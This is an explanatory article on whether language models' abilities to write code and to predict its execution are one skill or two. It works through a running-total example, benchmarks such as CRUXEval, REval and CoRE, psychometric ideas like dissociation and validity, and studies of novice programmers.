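# Writing code and predicting what it does: whether language models have one skill or two, and how to test it

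## The two tasks and where the question came from

Large language models, which learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it, can do two tasks with computer programs. In code synthesis, a model writes a program from a description of what it should do, and testers judge the result by running it. In execution prediction, a model gets a finished program and an input and predicts what the program will do, without running it. Researchers have asked whether these are one capability or two since at least 2021, when a team at Google found that its largest model could write a correct program for most of a set of simple Python tasks, given enough attempts, but could seldom predict what such programs return.

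### One function, both tasks

Take a small job: go through a list of whole numbers keeping a running total, set the total back to 0 whenever it goes above 10, and return the list of totals as they stand after each number. A model might write this Python function (the line numbers are only for reference):

```
1  def f(nums):
2      total = 0
3      out = []
4      for n in nums:
5          total = total + n
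6          if total > 10:
7              total = 0
8          out.append(total)
9      return out
```

A tester now runs the function on inputs with known answers. f([4, 9, 6]) should return [4, 0, 6], and f([10, 1]) should return [10, 0]. The second test catches a program that resets at 10 instead of above it. Comparing the program's text with a reference solution would not work, because a program with different variable names, or with lines 5 to 7 combined into one, does the same thing.

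In execution prediction, the model is given the nine lines of code without the description. In output prediction, it names the value that the function returns for a given input, such as [4, 9, 6]. The sure way to get the answer is to trace the code one step at a time. The table below has a row for each line executed, showing the values in memory just after it runs.

| Line | n | total | out | Next line |
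|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 0 | – | 3 |
| 3 | – | 0 | [] | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | [] | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | [] | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | [] | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | [4] | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | [4] | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 13 | [4] | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 13 | [4] | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | [4] | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | [4, 0] | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | [4, 0] | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | [4, 0] | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | [4, 0] | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | [4, 0, 6] | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | [4, 0, 6] | 9 |
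| 9 | 6 | 6 | [4, 0, 6] | end |

This kind of record is called an execution trace. It shows how each statement changes the values in memory and which statement runs next, which together make up the program's runtime semantics. The program's text does not show these directly. For example, line 7 runs in only one of the three passes, and which one depends on the value of total.

In state prediction, the model must name the values of variables at a given point in the run. For example, total is 13 just after line 5 in the second pass. That number never appears in the output, so a model can predict the output correctly and still get the state wrong. In input prediction, the model is given an output, such as [7, 0, 2], and must name an input for which f returns it. The lists [7, 4, 2] and [7, 50, 2] both work, as does [7, −7, 2], where the total falls to 0 without a reset.

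A programmer who has seen a hundred loops with a running total can write this function without computing any of these numbers, and a model may be able to do the same. That is a reason to suspect two skills. But whoever writes the function also has to put line 8 after the reset, and the natural way to get that right is to work out how the order affects the list (with the two lines swapped, the output would be [4, 13, 6]). On that view, good synthesis already includes some execution prediction.

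### What the benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for code models test synthesis. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set way of marking the answers. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites a review that counted 156 code benchmarks, 86 of which concern code generation.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem consists of a function header and a short description. The paper scores models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes every test. If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For pass@1, this equals c/n, the share of answers that pass.

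The same year, Austin, Odena and colleagues released Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). It has 974 beginner's tasks. For each, a crowdworker wrote a short description, a correct Python function and three tests.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* from programming contest problems and kept each problem's release date, so that a tester can mark a model only on problems newer than its training data. The benchmark covers both synthesis and output prediction. It also has a task named "test output prediction", but that task does not test the reading of code, because the model gets the problem description and an input but no program.

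SWE-bench Verified tests work on whole projects rather than single functions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each report, a model must edit the project's code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some tests were faulty, and models had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training.

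The usual reference for execution prediction is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), which uses programs written by a language model, Code Llama 34B. The model was given the name of one of 69 built-in Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, and asked to write a function that used the operation, along with five inputs for the function. This produced 102,000 functions, which were run to get the true outputs. Filters then removed code that a person could not follow unaided, namely code that was longer than 300 characters or involved decimal numbers, arithmetic on two large numbers, randomness or imported libraries. The benchmark consists of 800 functions drawn at random from the remainder, each 3 to 13 lines long and paired with one input and its output. The same functions are used to test both output prediction and input prediction.

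The authors estimate that a good programmer should be able to solve such a problem in about a minute without notes. One of the functions strips any a's from the end of a string and then any e's. Given "xxxxaaee", the first step does nothing because the string ends in e, and the second removes the e's, leaving "xxxxaa". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, incorrectly answered "xxxx".

### The 2021 experiment

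Most of Austin and colleagues' paper is about synthesis. They tested models of 244 million to 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest solved 59.6% of the MBPP test problems. They then took up the criticism, for which they cite the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that language models learn which words go together but nothing of what the words mean. This is hard to test with ordinary prose, but a program's meaning is defined exactly by the result of running it. Other researchers had already trained neural networks specifically to execute programs, and the Google team wanted to know how much of this ability a general model had picked up without such training.

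The team gave the 137-billion-parameter model the correct programs that the crowdworkers had written and asked what each would return for one of its test inputs. The model gave its single most probable answer, which counted only if it matched Python's result exactly. To find out what information the model used, the team varied the prompt, which could contain the code, the description, two examples of inputs with their outputs, or any combination of these. A harder version gave at most one example and required correct outputs for two inputs. The team also repeated everything after fine-tuning the model on execution problems, a short round of extra training.

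| Prompt contained | One output | Two outputs | One output, fine-tuned | Two outputs, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, examples | 28.8% | 11.6% | 27.4% | 12.0% |
| Description, examples | 28.6% | 12.8% | 28.2% | 13.0% |
| Examples | 27.2% | 10.2% | 26.2% | 13.0% |
| Code, description, examples | 24.6% | 9.8% | 23.2% | 8.4% |
| Description | 17.6% | 8.4% | 18.8% | 8.6% |
| Code | 16.4% | 8.6% | 20.8% | 9.0% |
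| Code, description | 15.6% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 8.2% |

The code fully determines the output, whereas infinitely many functions fit any two examples. A model that could follow code should therefore do best when given the code, and gain little from anything else. But the 137-billion-parameter model scored 16.4% from the code alone and 27.2% from examples alone. A description with examples did as well as code with examples, and adding the code to a description and examples lowered the score by four percentage points. The paper concludes that the models were "in some sense not really 'reading' the source code", and that a model trained on general text may be better at guessing a pattern from a couple of examples than at working through a program.

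With 500 test problems, chance alone moves a score near 28% by about two points either way, so the difference between 28.6% and 28.8% is too small to mean anything. The eleven-point lead of examples alone over code alone is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from easy guesses, because some MBPP functions return only True or False and the examples show at least what sort of answer to expect. The 16.4% may also overstate how well the model reads code, since MBPP functions have names like merge_sort, from which one can sometimes guess the output without reading the code. CRUXEval prevents this by calling every function f.

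The gap between writing and predicting was smaller than the headline figures suggest. The 59.6% counts a problem as solved if any one of 80 attempts passed the tests, while the execution score allows a single try. When the prompt included worked tasks, single attempts at synthesis passed about 15 to 17% of the time, roughly the model's success rate at predicting an output from code. The match is rough, because a program had to pass three tests while a prediction had to get one output right, and the team sampled programs with some randomness but took the most probable prediction. Still, on the most equal terms available, the 2021 model was bad at both tasks. The comparison of prompts is better evidence that the model lacked something.

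The programs that the models wrote are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When the team cut the tests shown in the prompt from three to one, the largest model solved only three fewer problems, so it was making little use of the tests to work out what the function should do. Asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, it wrote a program that returned the largest digit, which is a far more common exercise. Asked to remove the first and last occurrence of a character, it wrote one that removed every occurrence, which passed because no test string contained the character more than twice. But when the team wrote tougher tests for 50 problems, the model's programs still passed for 29 of the 33 it had solved.

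The first attempt to see whether training one skill affects the other fine-tuned models on 5,236 execution problems made from 374 MBPP tasks. This raised accuracy at predicting output from code alone by about four points, but did not help when prompts included examples. On synthesis, a model with 8 billion parameters gained nothing. The 137-billion-parameter model gained a little, with about 2.3% more attempts passing and 3.6% more problems solved, compared with the same model fine-tuned on synthesis. The paper suggests that larger models may be better at carrying knowledge over from execution to writing. However, many of the execution problems contained correct programs, and exposure to those might help a model write code regardless of what it learned about running it.

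The paper called the execution test "perhaps slightly unfair" because its models had not been trained on a large body of executions, as models in later experiments were. They had also seen little code by later standards. Their training text included web pages with code on them, about 18.7 billion tokens (word fragments) out of 2.81 trillion, but no collection of source files. The model also had to produce the answer at once, with no room to write out a trace like the one above. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model can predict execution. The question has lasted, and so has the method of changing what the prompt contains to see what a model uses.

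### Why the answer matters

In late 2026, language models are very good at synthesis, or writing code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the company's newest models with helping its engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

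Reviewing, debugging and verifying code all depend on understanding what it does when it runs. A reviewer has to foresee what a change will do, someone debugging a program has to find the step at which the values went wrong, and someone verifying it has to work out what it does on inputs that nobody has tried. If writing code and predicting its behavior are one capability, a high synthesis score is some evidence that a model can be trusted with this work too. If they are two, the score isn't evidence of that, and prediction has to be measured directly.

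A coding agent can often run the code, and then poor prediction does little harm. But a run tests only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and some code doesn't get even that check. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Spiess, 2025) notes that developers do not always review or test generated code before they deploy it, and cites studies that found incorrect or vulnerable generated code in production systems.

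Some researchers also want to use the model's judgement instead of running the code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a model sees a problem and its own solution and must say whether the solution is correct, answering only yes or no, without tests or written reasoning. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes models that learn to simulate programs step by step, including their own, and use the predicted outputs to choose among several candidate solutions. If the predictions are poor, that choice will be poor too, even if the model writes code well.

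## Deciding what "distinct" would mean

Researchers who call writing code and predicting its behavior "distinct" have made at least four different claims. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another, so a tester has to decide which claim to test before choosing a method.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak correlation: a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on the other | Models that write code equally well differ widely at execution prediction | Two reliable scores that match closely, among models of similar overall ability |
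| Two factors: differences among models come from two underlying abilities, not one | Prediction tests agree with each other more than general ability can explain, and so do synthesis tests | A single underlying ability that reproduces all the correlations in a varied set of tests |
| Separate training: training can move one skill without the other | Some training improves prediction and leaves synthesis where it was, or the reverse | Gains in one skill that always bring gains in the other |
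| Separate machinery: the model uses different internal parts for the two tasks | Disabling the parts needed for one task leaves the other intact | The same parts turning out to be necessary for both |

### How the claims come apart

Weak correlation is the easiest claim to test, because it requires only two scores per model. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Code?* (Liu, Ibrahimzada and colleagues, 2024) compared ten models and found that their ranking by the tests their code passed could differ greatly from their ranking by execution prediction. REval, a benchmark of runtime behavior, has also produced correlations of this kind. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when the two scores fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.

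Noise alone can make the correlation between two tests low. If r is the correlation between two skills, and a and b are the reliabilities of the tests (roughly, how well each test would agree with a repeat of itself), the observed correlation will be about r × √(ab). Two tests of the same skill, each with a reliability of 0.5, would therefore correlate at only 0.5. In contrast, a sample that ranges from tiny models to the largest will show a high correlation between almost any two tests, because large, heavily trained models do better at nearly everything.

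The two-factor claim needs several tests of each skill. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many scores. For the claim to hold, the factors have to separate writing from predicting. Finding a second factor is not enough, because one skill can produce several. In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) analyzed the exam answers of 38 students and needed two factors for the tracing questions alone, one for code with loops and one for code without. *Utilizing programming traces to explore and model the dimensions of novices' code-writing* (2023) reports four factors within code writing.

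Scores on prediction and synthesis can correlate weakly across models even when training one skill improves the other. Suppose two companies start with models that score 40% on both. Training on execution traces adds 30 points to prediction and 10 to synthesis, while training on contest solutions adds 10 to prediction and 30 to synthesis. One company trains only on traces, and its model ends up at 70% on prediction and 50% on synthesis. The other trains only on contest solutions, and its model ends up at 50% on prediction and 70% on synthesis. The model with the higher synthesis score has the lower prediction score because the companies chose different training data, even though each kind of training improved both skills.

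The scores for writing code and predicting what it does can also be weakly correlated when both tasks use the same machinery. Suppose each model uses one internal mechanism to both write and read loops, but a tester lets only some of the models think before answering. Those models can write down intermediate values, so they do far better at prediction, while all the models do about equally well on easy synthesis problems. The two scores are then almost unrelated, even though nothing inside the models separates the tasks.

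A strong correlation between two abilities doesn't show that they are the same. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but arms and legs have different muscles, and people can train them separately.

Whether the two skills can be trained separately is also a different question from whether they use separate machinery. Training adjusts parameters throughout a network, so it could improve two separate mechanisms at once. It could also improve prediction alone by teaching a model to write out its steps neatly, without changing how it represents code. Meta trained versions of its Code World Model with and without execution traces. That experiment is therefore evidence about whether the skills can be trained separately, and only indirectly about whether they use separate machinery.

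### What each task demands

To write a program, a model has to interpret the description, choose a method, recall the operations it needs and put them in valid code. None of this strictly requires working out a value, and a remembered pattern may be enough, as with the running-total function. A model can also fail at synthesis for reasons unrelated to design. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 misread an ambiguous description and wrote a function that returned the smallest number in a list, instead of using that number as a position and returning the item there. Once the prompt included an example input and output, the model wrote the right function.

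Predicting a program's output requires knowing the rule for each kind of statement, keeping track of the current values, and applying the rules step by step. It doesn't require designing a program. The Python interpreter is the extreme case, because it runs every valid program correctly but can't write one.

Readers of code use remembered patterns as well, and these can mislead them. Lister, Adams and colleagues (2004), in *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers*, gave students a loop that compares the lists [1, 2, 4, 7] and [1, 2, 5, 7] from the end backwards. It looks like code for counting the numbers the lists share, which would give 3, but it stops before it reaches the first position, so the answer is 2. About 65% of the students got it right, and the most common wrong answer was 3. A question like this separates tracing from pattern matching because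 they lead to different answers, whereas both would give 3 if the loop counted all the shared numbers.

Length causes a different problem. Consider three lines of Python, in which the percent sign gives the remainder after division:

```
x = 1
for i in range(1000000):
    x = (x * x + 11) % 1000000007
```

A programmer can explain exactly what this loop does and still have no practical way to find the final x by hand. Even rare errors can ruin a long trace. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete the 17-step trace of the running-total function correctly about 98% of the time. With the same grasp of each statement, it will complete a 1,000-step trace correctly about 37% of the time and a million-step trace almost never.

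Other long loops are easy to predict. One exam question that Lopez and colleagues used has a loop that adds the whole numbers from 0 to a limit. With a limit of 1,000,000, anyone who recognizes the sum and remembers the formula n(n + 1)/2 can answer 500,000,500,000 without tracing the loop. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how much understanding a prediction takes.

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker manages to do with it given limits such as memory and attention. An English speaker who gets lost in a sentence with four nested clauses still knows the grammar. Similarly, a wrong prediction of a program's output may come from a wrong idea of what a statement does or from losing track of a value.

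This defense could excuse any failure, so it needs a test. If a model's problem is performance, it should succeed when the task is easier to carry out, such as when the loop runs three times instead of a thousand, the question asks for the result of one pass, or the model is allowed to write out its steps. If it still gets the first pass wrong, length is not the explanation. The 2021 Google models had to answer at once, so their low scores could reflect a problem with either competence or performance. A tester comparing competence at the two tasks also has to make the same allowance for synthesis, for example by clarifying ambiguous descriptions.

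### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists infer how the mind is organized from what brain damage takes away. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., who could repeat back only one or two digits but whose long-term learning was normal. This is a single dissociation, because the damage impaired one ability and spared another. The patient H.M. showed the opposite pattern. After brain surgery he could repeat digits normally but formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Together the two cases form a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

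For language models, the intervention is usually training. Training that improves prediction but leaves synthesis unchanged would show a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require some other training that improves synthesis but leaves prediction unchanged.

The standard objection to a single dissociation is that one task may be harder than the other. If both tasks depend on a single ability, damage that halves this ability may ruin performance on the hard task and make no visible difference to the easy one. With training, the problem often arises when one score is already near its maximum. If a model already solves 97% of a set of synthesis problems, an improvement in the shared ability may raise its prediction score by 20 points and barely change its synthesis score.

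Difficulty cannot explain a double dissociation in this way. Suppose one copy of a model is trained on execution and another on synthesis, and the first becomes the better predictor while the second becomes the better writer. If a single ability, s, determined both scores, and neither score ever fell as s rose, each copy would need a higher s than the other. That is impossible, so the two scores must depend on more than one quantity.

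That quantity could be familiarity with an answer format rather than a separate mechanism, since a model trained on outputs also learns how to present them. David Plaut argued in 1995 that damage to even a single artificial neural network can produce a double dissociation. In his network, damage to one part hurt the reading of abstract words more, and severe damage to another part hurt the reading of concrete words more, although both parts helped to read both kinds of word. A double dissociation in training is therefore strong evidence that two skills can be trained separately, but weaker evidence that they use separate mechanisms.

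An exam in data structures shows how easily a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for a difference between skills. Pelchen, Mathieson and Lister (2020), in *On the Evidence for a Learning Hierarchy in Data Structures Exams*, studied 278 students who had to trace code and explain in plain English what code was for. They paired one tracing question, which 44% of the class got right, with explanation questions of varying difficulty.

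| Explanation question | Traced correctly, explained wrongly | Explained correctly, traced wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: check whether a linked list is in descending order (25% right) | 70 students | 13 students |
| Easy: add up a list of numbers (about two-thirds right) | 25 students | 76 students |

Results on the hard question suggest that students can trace code before they can explain it, while results on the easy question suggest the reverse. An earlier study had concluded that the usual order of skills reverses by the time students reach such a course, but Pelchen and colleagues attribute that finding to questions of unequal difficulty. Researchers could make the same mistake with a model if they compared its score on hard execution problems with its score on easy synthesis problems and concluded from the gap that it lacks a skill.

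### Convergent and discriminant validity

A difference between two tests means little without some idea of how much two tests of the same skill would differ. To make that comparison, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. Measures of one trait should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

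The test methods matter because two tests can correlate through a shared format rather than a shared skill. Suppose a tester measures synthesis by having models write programs and by having them choose the correct program from four, then measures output prediction with the same two formats. If writing and predicting are different skills, the two synthesis tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a prediction test. If the two multiple-choice tests correlate most strongly, the scores mostly reflect skill at multiple choice. HumanEval and CRUXEval alone cannot support this comparison, because HumanEval uses hand-written problems and CRUXEval uses short functions generated by a model. A weak correlation between them could come from the difference in skill or the difference in material.

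*A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills* (Venables, Tan and Lister, 2009) compared code writing with tracing in 32 students at the end of a first programming course. The students did three writing tasks. Two needed loops, and the third, about speeding fines, needed nested conditions. They also answered nine multiple-choice questions that involved tracing loops.

| Scores compared | R² | r |
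|---|---|---|
| The two loop-writing tasks with each other | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Loop writing with the speeding-fine task | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Tracing with all three writing tasks | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Tracing with loop writing | 0.45 | 0.67 |

These figures give little evidence that tracing and writing are different skills. The two loop-writing tasks do agree much more closely than tracing and writing do (top and third rows). But writing loops and writing conditions agree barely better than tracing and writing (second row), and with 32 students the difference between 0.73 and 0.71 is meaningless. Anyone who took these figures as proof that tracing is distinct from writing would also have to split writing into two skills.

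Allowing for measurement noise further weakens the case for two skills. The nine tracing questions had a reliability of 0.87, and the agreement among the writing tasks implies a reliability of roughly 0.84 for those tasks together. Correcting the correlation of 0.71 for this noise, by dividing it by √(0.87 × 0.84), raises it to about 0.83. The skills may still differ, but some of the remaining gap may come from the format, because the students chose tracing answers from a list and wrote their programs freely.

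### What happened with human beginners

Computing teachers studied this question in students before language models existed. In 2001, a group working at several universities found that many students could not write a simple program after their introductory courses. One explanation was that they could not break a problem into parts. A 2004 study by Lister, Adams and colleagues tested another explanation, that many could not follow code. Students answered 12 multiple-choice questions, in which they had to predict the result of running code or choose a missing piece of it. Of the 556 students who answered all 12, 23% scored 4 or less, while guessing would give about 3. More than half of the 556 students came from one institution, and the share was 29% without it.

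Students in this population who trace code well also tend to write it well. Lopez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the two skills, after removing what each student's mark on an essay question could predict. With only 38 students, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75. The correlation with writing was 0.63 for tracing loops and 0.30 for tracing code without loops. But the code without loops was easier (students averaged 77% on it and 48% on loops), and an easy test does little to separate good students from very good ones. Tracing loops and explaining code together accounted for 46% of the variation in writing scores.

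The relationship between tracing code and writing it looks more like a minimum requirement than a steady rise. *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills* (Lister, Fidge and Teague, 2009) studied 146 Python students who had done well on simpler questions. Of the 86 who traced all three loop or recursion problems correctly, 65% gave a good answer to a writing problem, compared with 53% of those who traced two, 11% of the 18 who traced one, and none of the 4 who traced none. That about a third of those who traced all three did not write a good answer fits the idea that tracing does not require design. Writing well without tracing well was rare, though one student did so after doing poorly at both tracing and explaining.

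Several of these researchers suspected a hierarchy in which students learn to trace, then to explain, then to write. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, tested this with more than 600 students in a Python course. Because students could run code during the exams, most tracing questions left out a value and asked for one that would produce a given output, which is close to input prediction. The team fitted every possible arrangement of four skills (tracing, explaining, writing, and putting jumbled lines in order) to the exam scores. Among the 151 arrangements that put writing last, a simplified version of the Lopez hierarchy ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th on the four exams. No arrangement fit best on more than one exam. The team concluded that the skills correlate too strongly to tell from exam scores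 which depends on which, and that only a teaching experiment could settle the question.

The few teaching experiments disagree. In *Comprehension First*, Nelson, Xie and Ko (2017) randomly assigned students to spend about four hours with either a tutor that taught tracing without any code writing or a writing tutorial. On a 27-question test of programming knowledge, the tracing group gained 3.89 points and the writing group 2.42. The tracing group learned more on 8 of 13 tracing problems, while the writing group learned more on 3 of 9 code-completion problems. This weakly resembles a double dissociation, but the tutorials also covered different topics. The groups' averages on a later midterm, which the team used as a rough measure of writing, did not differ significantly (77% and 76%), but all the students had also been attending a programming course in the meantime.

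Nelson and colleagues cite an older experiment with a computer tutor for LISP, in which adding exercises on evaluating code to writing exercises did not improve students' code writing. However, Fowler and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which students wrote better code after practicing tracing, mainly because they made fewer syntax errors. The "common elements" theory, which Pennington and colleagues (1995) call the dominant account in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills*, gives a reason to expect little transfer. It holds that learners store a skill as rules for what to do in a given situation, and that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share rules. The rules for writing a loop can differ from the rules for working out what that same loop does.

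These studies are a good reason to expect a correlation in models too, but it may only reflect general improvement. Students who work hard get better at everything their course teaches, and so do models whose developers spend more on training. The minimum requirement is less likely to carry over. A beginner remembers little code, and so has to trace a new program to check that it does what it should. A language model has seen more programs than any person could read, and could in principle write a familiar one without that check. The order in which students learn is no guide either, because a model sees code, explanations and sample outputs mixed together.

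The experiment that Fowler and colleagues ask for is also much easier to run on models. They note that testing every order of teaching four skills would take 24 classes, each with different students. A tester can train one copy of a model on execution and another on synthesis, knowing that the two copies started out identical.

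## Choosing tests of prediction and matching their conditions

How a model's writing compares with its predicting depends on which task is used to measure prediction. Researchers have used at least seven tasks, and one model's scores on them can differ by tens of points even on the same programs. The table shows each task applied to the running-total function f from the first section, which resets its total to 0 (line 7) whenever the total goes above 10.

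| Task | Question about f | Answer | How to be right without following the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | What does f([4, 9, 6]) return? | [4, 0, 6] | Recognize a familiar program |
| Input prediction | Which input makes f return [7, 0, 2]? | [7, 4, 2], among others | Try something that resembles the output |
| Line coverage | Does line 7 run on [4, 9, 6]? | Yes | Guess "yes", since most lines usually run |
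| Next statement | What runs after line 8 in the first pass? | Line 4 | Name the line printed below, which is often right (here it is wrong) |
| Variable value | What is total just after line 5 in the second pass? | 13 | Copy a number from the code or the input |
| Checkpoint state | What are total and out just before the third pass? | 0 and [4, 0] | Work back from a guessed output |
| Redirecting the run | Change [4, 2] so that line 7 runs | [4, 9], among others | Read line 6 and put in a huge number |

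### What each task can show

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced REval in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*. The benchmark includes four of these tasks: line coverage, variable value, next statement and output. Its 3,152 problems come from HumanEval and from ClassEval, a set of hand-written Python classes. They tested 15 models, which mostly had to answer immediately.

The models averaged 61.0% on line coverage, where random guessing gets half the questions right. They averaged 35.6% on variables (value and type both had to be correct), 19.4% on the next statement and 61.8% on output. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of them, scored 88.4%, 71.4%, 57.7% and 82.6% on the same four tasks, in that order.

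The next-statement scores are low partly because the team preferred to ask about the last statement of a block, after which execution may jump elsewhere. In one function, a loop looks for a number's largest prime factor. The last line in the loop updates the best factor so far, and the line below it returns the result. For the input 15, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B both answered that the return comes next. But the update happens only when the loop has reached 3 or 5, and the loop continues to 15, so execution goes back to the top of the loop.

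Models correctly named the output three times as often as the next statement, which is still odd because the output depends on every statement before it. Either they often reached the output without tracing the program, or the steps they were asked about were much harder than a typical step.

REval's consistency scores are weak evidence that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 did not read all their answers about a run off one trace. REval orders its four tasks as coverage, value, next statement and output, and assumes that each builds on the one before. A model earns full marks for getting all four right, half for only the first three, a quarter for only the first two, an eighth for only the first, and nothing for any other pattern. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 scored 20.6. These are close to the scores of about 43 and 20 that their separate accuracies would imply if success on one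 task had no bearing on success on the others. A model that read all four answers off one trace should score higher, because a correct trace would make all four right together.

Line coverage becomes a much harder test when the model has to list every line that runs on a given input. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) paired this task with a second one, changing the input so that the run enters a branch it had missed. They argue that a model that understands a program should be able to do both, a property they call duality. Their benchmark sets both tasks on 445 programs from CRUXEval, HumanEval and PythonSaga, which is harder and has deeper nesting and recursion. The table gives pass@1 for three of the 13 models. The last column is the product of the two separate scores, which is what the joint score would be if success on the two tasks were independent.

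| Model and programs | Lines executed | Redirecting | Both right | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, PythonSaga | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, CRUXEval | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PythonSaga | 36.2% | 83.0% | 29.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CRUXEval | 15.8% | 49.3% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
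| Llama 3.3 70B, PythonSaga | 0.0% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's main measure is the joint score, but it adds almost nothing to the separate scores, which are more informative. For example, Llama 3.3 could not correctly list the executed lines of any PythonSaga program, yet for half of the programs it found an input that made execution take a different branch. One wrong line makes the whole list incorrect, but many inputs may reach a given branch, and a model can often find one by reading a single condition.

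Models also did better when the team removed the original input and asked for any input that would reach the branch. GPT-5 Mini rose from 77.0% to 93.0% on the HumanEval programs. Hasanov and colleagues take this as a sign that changing an input demands deeper causal reasoning. But they marked both versions only on whether the branch ran, so a model could have ignored the original input and still passed. The original input may have lowered scores just by distracting the models.

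Input prediction also has many right answers, so a tester has to mark each answer by running the code on it. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that prints 80 for the inputs 80 and 970. Four models proposed 54 and 3, which look wrong but also give 80.

Of the seven tasks, input prediction and redirecting are the closest to synthesis, because the model has to find something that meets a requirement rather than work out a value that is already fixed. A tester who wants to know whether synthesis differs from following a run should therefore rely mainly on predictions of outputs, states and full lists of executed lines.

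### Right outputs and wrong states

A reader who wrongly thought that f replaces every number above 8 with 0 would still correctly predict [4, 0, 6] for the input [4, 9, 6]. Asking for the value of total after line 5 in the second pass exposes the mistake, because the answer is 13 and this reader would say 9. A second input can also expose it, such as [4, 5], for which f returns [4, 9] but this reader would predict [4, 5].

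In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in language models. They had seven models solve 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and kept 255 correct programs, about four per problem, each written differently. They then recorded execution traces and had models pick out error-prone steps and write questions about them, such as what value a variable has just after a loop ends. Five experts checked the questions and kept 243.

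In the table, a problem counts toward the output score only if the model correctly predicts every output of every program, about 33 predictions per problem. The state score is the share of questions about intermediate steps that the model answered correctly. The direct prompt was to give only the answer, and the other was to execute the program step by step.

| Model | Outputs, direct | States, direct | Outputs, step by step | States, step by step |
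|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8% | 27.7% | 51.7% | 64.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1% | 61.9% | 56.0% | 63.0% |

The way GPT-5 and o3 handled the direct prompt is a more likely cause of their wrong intermediate states than an inability to work them out. Gao and colleagues call the pattern in GPT-5's direct answers "superficial execution", meaning correct outputs without correct reasoning about the steps between. But with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5's state score more than tripled while its output score hardly changed, so it could work out most of the states it had got wrong. Under the direct prompt, Claude 3.7 got three times as many states right as GPT-5, although it was far worse at outputs. GPT-5 and o3 also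 reason before they answer by default, whatever the prompt.

With step-by-step prompts, seven of the eight models had state scores between 63% and 68%, though their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. Since models of such different ability had such similar state scores, the questions may be at fault, and perhaps a third of them have ambiguous or wrong answer keys. The strict percentages are also all multiples of 1/91, which does not fit a benchmark of 60 problems.

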